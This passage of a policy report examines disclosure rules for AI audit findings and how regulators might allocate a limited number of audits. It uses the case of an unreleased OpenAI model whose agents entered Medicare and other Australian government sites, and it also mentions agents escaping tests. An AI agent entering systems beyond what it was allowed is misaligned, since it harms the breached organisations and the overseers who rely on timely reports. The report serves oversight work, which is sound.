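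A report to the state may not reach anyone else either. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law, and Illinois did the same. Illinois officials will publish only anonymised, combined information about incidents in their annual reports, the first due by January 2029. If an AI agent had entered a company's systems, the company could not learn about it from such a report.

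### The Medicare breach

A case in Australia shows what can happen when the developer alone decides whom to tell. In June 2026, an unreleased model that OpenAI was evaluating entered a data portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. The dates below come mainly from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

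| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The model accessed non-public Medicare statistics | Apparently nobody |
| August | OpenAI found the access while reviewing training incidents after the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a publicly listed government address | Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach | The public |
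| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney | |

The model got in on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI said the model had not accessed any personal health records or sensitive data. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026) reported that the agents had entered at least four Australian government websites, a figure that was at least five by the time of the hearing.

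Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he called the company's response "not good enough" and agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. OpenAI therefore held information that Services Australia needed and could not easily have obtained by itself. During the delay, the agency could not check what else the model had touched, close the weakness or warn other agencies.

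Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on documents tabled in parliament in November, which show that the email initially went unread and that the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The public learned of it five days later.

Eighty-four days passed between the breach and the email disclosing it. OpenAI found the breach in August, so it was unaware for at least 44 days and then waited between 10 and 40 days to send the email. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the email forward by at least a week and perhaps by more than a month. Only better monitoring could have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed. The outside investigators at OpenAI could not have found the breach, because the period they had agreed to study began on 26 June, after it happened.

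In October, the Australian government was considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome such a rule. By then, the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

### Reasons to limit disclosure

Keeping some audit findings secret protects other people as well as the developer. An auditor's report might include the exact prompts that made a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, or describe a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed. Publishing either would help attackers. Reports can also contain trade secrets, such as training methods, which rivals could copy without paying for the research.

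Secrecy may also make people more candid. Cooley warns that audit reports could show regulators where to look and become evidence in lawsuits, and advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. An engineer who expects a remark to appear in a lawsuit may not tell the auditor that a test was rushed. Companies that must disclose faults might also look less hard for them. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a developer must report whatever its risk assessments find, but no law sets a minimum standard for those assessments, it has a reason to do fewer or weaker ones. They suggest setting minimum standards and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports.

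A regulator can learn from anonymized findings how often agents escape from tests, but a hospital can't use them to find out whether its own supplier's agents did. Most reasons for secrecy apply only to particular details. The hospital needs to know that a chatbot miscalculates doses for children, but it doesn't need the prompts that revealed the fault, the model's training method or the name of the engineer who admitted rushing a test.

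### Reasons to tell more people

People at risk who are told of a finding can often protect themselves before the developer fixes the problem. Doctors can check a chatbot's doses by hand, and a website's operator can change its passwords. Business customers may also be able to suspend a service under their contracts, which puts more pressure on a developer than a confidential recommendation would.

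Other developers who are told about a fault can look for it in their own systems. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites, which it could hardly have said with confidence without knowing what to look for. Arnold and Llerena add that a flaw in widely used software can affect many companies at once, and that outside experts asked useful questions about the Hugging Face attack because they could discuss it in public.

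Within days of Hugging Face going public about the intrusion, OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents. It then reviewed earlier incidents and found the Medicare breach. If Hugging Face had dealt with the intrusion quietly, Services Australia might have been told of the breach much later.

Publicity can also speed up repairs. Suppose that publishing a fault immediately would give attackers a 50% chance of using it before the developer could repair it. If the developer keeps the fault secret, attackers have a 0.5% chance of finding it each day. Secrecy is safer if the repair takes 30 days, because the chance that attackers find the fault in that time is 14%. If nobody is pressing the developer and the repair takes 200 days, the chance rises to 63%, which is higher than the 50% risk from immediate publication. The two options are equally dangerous at about 138 days, so a period of secrecy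 needs a deadline.

### Staged disclosure

Most of these arguments are compatible if different people learn different things at different times. Under staged disclosure, a law could work as follows:

1. Within 72 hours of finding credible evidence that its system has harmed or entered another organisation, the developer tells that organisation and the regulator what it knows.
2. The regulator receives the auditor's full report when the developer does.
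3. Customers receive a prompt warning about unsafe uses, without the details an attacker would need.
4. The public receives a redacted report within 30 days, and each redaction about a fault expires once the developer has repaired it or after a fixed period, such as 90 days, unless the regulator extends it.

Researchers who report flaws to developers already use a similar delay, but the 90 days would be too short for some faults. If a developer has published a model's weights, for example, it cannot recall every copy, and publishing the withheld details would help attackers indefinitely. The regulator would need the power to keep such details secret for longer, but it should have to publish how often it does so, so that extensions don't become routine.

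Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely, and a regulator's records of unrepaired faults would attract hackers. Under SB 315, only officials with a specific need to know can see reports on internal use, and the same rule would be sensible for full audit reports. Sending the full report to a regulator still seems worth the risk, since the regulator cannot order or check a repair without knowing what is wrong. Sending it to thousands of customers would be harder to justify.

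The first step is the most important, because the victim may have no other way to find out. KQED notes that California already requires companies to disclose when hackers steal data from them. That duty falls on the breached organisation, so it would not have helped in the Medicare case, where the victim didn't know about the breach. For AI agents, the duty has to fall on the developer as well.

A duty to warn should also require more than sending an email. The developer could be required to use a listed security contact and keep trying until someone acknowledged the warning, and governments would have to keep those contacts up to date. Kwon said OpenAI had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". Early warnings will sometimes be wrong, and an agency that receives many false ones may start to ignore them. Requiring credible evidence that an AI agent entered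 a particular system would filter out the vaguest warnings, and the developer could correct errors in the others later.

A duty to notify does not specify how hard a developer must search for incidents. OpenAI told Australians that it was spending more than $500,000 a day on computing to review about 50 petabytes of records for incidents. A smaller company could not afford that, and if the law required notice only of incidents the company had found, it could save money by not looking. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by requiring developers to keep and monitor records of what their agents do outside the company, which would make later searches cheaper.

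Faults in ordinary products raise a different difficulty, because the developer often doesn't know who is affected. If an auditor finds that hiring software wrongly rejects older applicants, the developer may know which employers use the software but not who applied. It could notify the employers, who could then contact the people they rejected and reconsider their applications. Employers have little reason to do this voluntarily, since it would invite complaints and perhaps lawsuits. A law that required developers to notify only their customers would therefore leave the applicants uninformed.

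## How to divide a limited number of audits

Disclosure rules help only if an auditor has examined the company. There are too few qualified auditors to examine every AI developer thoroughly and often, so a regulator has to decide where to send them. It can audit all developers in turn, pick some at random, or follow up complaints and other warnings. Economists have studied these choices for workplaces, factories and taxpayers, which are far more numerous than AI developers.

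### Budgets, staff and the cost of an audit

The US government's testing centre, CAISI, has a small budget, though published figures differ. Members of Congress, in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), put its share of the previous year's appropriation at $10 million, while IFP, a think tank, gives an operating budget of $15 million. In June 2026, CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set out a plan to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year (*Budget Updates and Discussion*, 2026). Sexton wants at least $100 million a year. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

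The European Commission's evaluation unit has 36 people. In 2023, the UK government put an initial £100 million into what became its AI Security Institute, but that money also paid for research. Outside government, only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating frontier AI.

None of these figures shows how many audits anyone could carry out in a year. Illinois's compulsory audits don't begin until 2028, so the cost of a routine one is still unknown. As a rough guide, investigating a single incident, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, took three people six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 worth of model use. An audit of a whole company would take much longer.

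The number of audits a regulator can complete depends heavily on how long each one takes and how large the team is. If the Commission's 36 evaluators did nothing but audits for ten months of the year, they could complete 30 in teams of six that took two months over each audit, but only seven in teams of 12 that took four months. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. If he is right, the lower figure is more realistic.

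Lawmakers also affect the workload when they decide which models to cover. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for treaties with thresholds from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, well below the 10<sup>26</sup> in US laws and bills. A lower threshold would catch more of the dangerous models, but auditors would have less time for each model unless their number also grew.

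### What random inspections achieve

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces the agency had not chosen. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. Levine (2012) told a House subcommittee that the fall in injuries appeared to last at least five years, and that the researchers had found no harm to employment, sales or the firms' survival. He estimated very roughly that each inspection saved $230,000 in medical costs, lost production and lost earnings.

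The evidence is a little weaker than the title suggests. The US Department of Labor noted in a review that the researchers did not have the list the agency had used to draw its random sample, so they had to build a comparison group of similar firms. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected workplaces they visited. The department rated the causal evidence as moderate.

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) later provided a better test by holding lotteries to decide which of the most hazardous workplaces on its list to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* describes the results for 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. In the preplanned analysis, an inspection reduced serious injuries by 4%, or 0.8 injuries per workplace, over about four years. This narrowly missed the usual standard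 for statistical significance. Within three years of the lottery, OSHA also inspected 24% of the workplaces that hadn't been selected, which would tend to hide some of the effect.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) gives a higher estimate of 2.4 fewer serious injuries, or 9%, over five years for the same programme. The true effect is therefore uncertain, but both studies suggest that visiting a dangerous workplace can make it safer even if nobody has complained about it.

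AI audits may not bring the same benefit. An OSHA inspection cost about $3,400, so it could pay for itself by preventing, on average, a small fraction of one serious injury. An AI audit could cost hundreds of times as much. An AI auditor may also find a fault that nobody knows how to fix, whereas an inspector who finds a machine without a guard knows how to make it safe.

### Choosing where to look

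Regulators can often do better than a lottery. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the inspection rate at randomly chosen factories. Those factories became only slightly more compliant.

The regulator found fewer extreme polluters on the random visits than on the visits it chose itself. Left to its own judgement, it inspected half of the factories less than once a year but might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues built a model of the regulator's decisions and estimated that its chosen inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would. The figure comes from simulations, so it depends on the model as well as the experiment.

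The regulator achieved this despite having poor information about pollution. That is encouraging for AI regulators, who also have to act on incomplete warnings. But the Indian officials were looking for a familiar kind of fault and could return to the same factory many times. An AI regulator opening its first cases has no such experience, and its early guesses may be little better than chance.

Even an experienced regulator can choose badly if it looks only at past problems. When choosing where to inspect, OSHA tended to favour workplaces with high injury rates in earlier years. Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict where an inspection would prevent the most injuries, and found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many by inspecting those workplaces instead. Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have worked nearly as well. *Making Workplaces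 Safer Through Machine Learning*, their article in The Regulatory Review, explains that a workplace with a bad record may not be the most dangerous one today, or the one where an inspection would help most.

The same applies to AI developers. Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented company from earlier sections, had ten security incidents last year and has already hired a team to rebuild its controls. A rival had three incidents and has done nothing about them. Auditing the rival might prevent more harm. But a regulator could not train a reliable prediction program on data from only a few dozen developers, so it would have to rely on judgement and check how well that judgement worked.

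Incident reports can also lead a regulator to audit the wrong developers. A researcher writing for the Center for Progressive Reform found that OSHA's use of reported injury rates often sent inspectors to firms that followed the rules. It also missed firms that under-reported injuries or whose dangerous conditions had not yet hurt anyone. An AI developer that monitors its agents closely will find and report more incidents than one that barely looks, so a regulator that audits whoever reports the most incidents punishes good monitoring.

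### Judging audits that follow a complaint

None of these studies directly measures how well complaints guide inspections. Levine notes that about half of US workplace inspections follow complaints or accidents, but he and his colleagues studied only random inspections, partly because the others are hard to evaluate.

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because injuries usually fall after a sudden rise, whether or not an inspector visits. Suppose an AI developer averages four security incidents a year, has nine in one year through bad luck, and then returns to four. If a regulator audited it after the bad year, the audit would seem to have cut incidents by more than half, even if it had no effect. To measure the audit's effect, the regulator would need to compare the developer with others that had a similarly bad year but no audit.

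An audit can also make a company look worse by improving its records. After OSHA imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few large plants for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. Levine and colleagues avoided this problem by using workers' compensation claims, which inspections do not affect in the same way. AI regulators should also expect reported incidents to rise after an audit. They could learn more from reports by victims, or from repeating the same tests a year later.

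### Why some audits should be random

A regulator that audits only the companies it suspects never finds out what share of the others are faulty. Auditing a few of the others at random gives it an unbiased estimate of that share and shows whether its method of choosing suspects works. The outside investigators at OpenAI similarly used a random sample to find out how much their collection of transcripts had missed.

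A few random audits can reliably detect only widespread faults. If a regulator audits four companies at random and finds nothing, the true share of faulty companies could be as high as 53% at the 95% confidence level, even if the audits never miss a fault. After 20 clean audits, the upper limit drops to 14%. A regulator with few audits should therefore combine its random results over several years, although the companies may change in that time.

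Random selection also gives companies that draw no suspicion a reason to behave well. The best evidence comes from a Danish experiment on more than 40,000 income tax filers, described in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011). The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of the filers and did not audit the others. The next year, it sent letters to some people in both groups warning that they might be audited.

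Kleven and colleagues found that people who had been through a tax audit had substantially higher self-reported income afterwards. Letters warning of a possible audit also raised self-reported income, and had a larger effect when they stated a higher chance of an audit. This suggests that a company will take less care if it works out that it will never be chosen. The effect on AI developers could be larger or smaller, since they have expert staff who can calculate the odds and lawyers who can dispute a finding.

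The Danish study also suggests where few audits are needed. People hid almost none of the income that employers and banks reported to the tax authority, but hid a substantial share of what they had to report themselves. If cloud companies told a regulator how much computing power each developer rented, the regulator would need few audits to check those figures. Auditors could focus on what only the developer can report, such as why it released a model despite a warning from its own staff.

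Random selection makes less sense for the largest developers, because there are few of them and a fault at any one could do enormous damage. A regulator can audit all of them and still choose at random what to examine inside each company. Suppose Larkfield made 400 safety decisions last year and broke its own policy in 40 of them. An auditor who examined 20 decisions at random would have an 88% chance of finding at least one breach. Larkfield could not prepare by tidying up only the records the auditor would read, because it could not predict which ones those would be.

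### Schemes that combine triggers

The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act combined routine audits with extra ones at the request of CAISI's director. The routine audits would have taken place twice a year, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

But every extra audit takes staff who might otherwise be doing a routine one. If five developers each had two routine audits a year, the auditors would have to complete ten before they could take on anything else. Halving the frequency would free staff for five urgent audits, but some faults would go undiscovered for up to six months longer. The draft made developers hire the auditors, which would save the government money but not increase the number of qualified auditors.

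The FRONTIER Act adds tiers by company size, with the most demanding audits for the largest developers. This is a sensible use of scarce auditors if larger developers could do more damage. But companies just below a threshold know they will avoid the next tier's audits as long as they stay there. A few random audits below each threshold would make them less certain of this and show whether the threshold is in the right place.

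Regulators might also want to audit companies with good records less often, but Levine's testimony includes a warning from workplace safety. OSHA runs a voluntary programme for safe workplaces, whose members have injury rates far below their industry's average. But a workplace must have a below-average rate to join and stay in the programme, so the low rates do not show that the programme made anyone safer.

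Levine imagines 100 average firms that adopt the programme's methods, which in his example have no effect. Injuries fall at some of the firms by chance, and only those firms can join the programme, so its members appear to have improved after adopting the methods. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it excused developers with clean audits and then cited their clean records as proof that the policy worked. It should keep the excused developers in the random draw.

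### Public and private auditors

Governments could cover more audits with the same staff by leaving some of the work to private auditors. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein et al., 2024) examines nine auditing regimes in other industries to decide which parts of an AI audit should be public and which private. It recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical audits of models, especially those that need access to a model's internals, because these audits involve sensitive information and verifying the developer's claims is expensive. Private auditors, supervised by public bodies, could audit governance and security and run tests that need only ordinary access to the model.

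The division makes good use of existing skills, because private firms already audit governance and security in other industries. But it leaves governments with the hardest part. Stein and colleagues think public bodies in a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the US might need hundreds of employees to do this work, compared with the 36 in the Commission's evaluation unit.

Sexton's comparison of CAISI with licensed private auditors supports part of this division. A government agency can use classified information more easily, which matters in judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon. But agencies can be slow and open to political pressure, and private auditors could become "rubber stamps" because the developers pay them. Virginia has put off the choice with a new law that, DLA Piper reports, only requires officials to study whether a system of licensed private auditors would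 be feasible and what effect it would have.

When two bodies split an audit, neither may know what the other has found. Suppose public auditors find that a model is very good at designing viruses, and a private firm finds that the developer's computers are easy to break into. Each finding is worrying alone, but together they are an emergency. Scholefield and colleagues propose that an international network of government institutes oversee audits of models, security and governance, and have the power to pause development. A national regulator that received all the reports could also connect the findings.

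A regulator could divide the work by trigger as well as by subject. Private auditors could do the routine audits, which are predictable enough for firms to hire and train staff in advance. Public auditors could do most of the for-cause audits, where the developer has the strongest reason to want a lenient auditor. They could also repeat a random sample of the private audits, as in the Gujarat experiment. Public auditors would spend less time on this than on doing every audit themselves, but they would still need enough expertise to recognise a poor audit.

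### Dividing 20 audits

Suppose a regulator can pay for 20 audits a year and oversees 80 developers. Eight are very large. Of the 72 smaller ones, 12 have drawn a serious warning this year, such as a credible report from an employee. Each audit finds 80% of serious faults, developers fix whatever the auditors find, and for simplicity there are no false alarms. All the figures are invented.

| Group | Developers | Chance of a serious fault | Damage from an unfixed fault | Faults found per audit | Damage prevented per audit |
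|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 8 | 10% | $2 billion | 0.08 | $160 million |
| Smaller, with a warning | 12 | 40% | $100 million | 0.32 | $32 million |
| Smaller, no warning | 60 | 5% | $100 million | 0.04 | $4 million |

The regulator gives routine audits to very large developers, for-cause audits to those with a warning, and random audits to the rest. It is unsure about the 5% in the last row, because 20% of the developers without a warning might be faulty if complaints are a poor guide to faults. The fourth column of the next table gives the chance that the random audits would find at least one fault if the figure were 20%.

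| Routine, for-cause and random audits | Faults found | Damage prevented | Chance of a find if 20% are faulty | Chance that a developer without a warning gets an audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 12 and 0 | 4.5 | $1,664 million | 0% | 0% |
| 8, 10 and 2 | 3.9 | $1,608 million | 29% | 3% |
| 8, 8 and 4 | 3.4 | $1,552 million | 50% | 7% |
| 8, 4 and 8 | 2.2 | $1,440 million | 75% | 13% |
| 4, 12 and 4 | 4.3 | $1,040 million | 50% | 7% |
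| All 20 drawn at random from the 80 | 1.7 | $476 million | 92% | 25% |

A regulator that chooses all 20 audits at random learns the most about the developers without warnings, but prevents less than a third as much damage as it would with the best split. A regulator that holds no random audits prevents the most damage if its figures are right, but has no way of finding out if they are wrong.

Moving four audits from the routine group to the for-cause group changes the split from 8, 8 and 4 to 4, 12 and 4. This finds about one more fault a year but allows $512 million more damage, because the faults it misses are at the largest developers. A regulator that reported its success as the number of faults found would make this change and think it had improved. The routine audits are worth keeping as long as a fault at a very large developer would do more than $400 million of damage. With the figures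 in the table, they would be as good value as for-cause audits even if they cost five times as much.

If the regulator moves four audits from the for-cause group to the random group, changing the split from 8, 12 and 0 to 8, 8 and 4, it finds about 1.1 fewer faults and gives up $112 million. In return, if 20% of the developers without warnings are faulty, it has a 50% chance of finding at least one of them within a year and an 88% chance within three years. A single find would not show that the rate is as high as 20%, because there is a 15% chance of one in the first year even if only 5% are faulty.

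If 5% of the 60 developers without a warning are faulty, that is about three developers, and warnings identify nearly two-thirds of the faulty smaller developers. If 20% are faulty, that is about 12, and warnings identify fewer than a third. The regulator would then have good reason to improve its complaints system or ask for a larger budget.

Deterrence could also justify the random audits, but in this example they would have to prevent about 1.1 faults a year among the 60 developers, more than a third of the three expected. A 7% chance of an audit seems unlikely to deter that many. Suppose a developer saves $1 million by skipping a safeguard. With four random audits, each with an 80% chance of detecting this, the penalty would have to exceed about $19 million for the developer to lose money on average. With two, it would have to exceed about $38 million, and with none, no penalty would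 be large enough. The maximum penalty in Illinois for a first violation is $1 million.

A new regulator should probably start with something like 8, 8 and 4, since it knows the least about how reliable its warnings are. If the random audits find very little after three years, it can move to 8, 10 and 2. Because it cannot know in January how many serious warnings will arrive by December, it can hold the for-cause audits in reserve and, in the autumn, reassign any unused ones to developers drawn at random.
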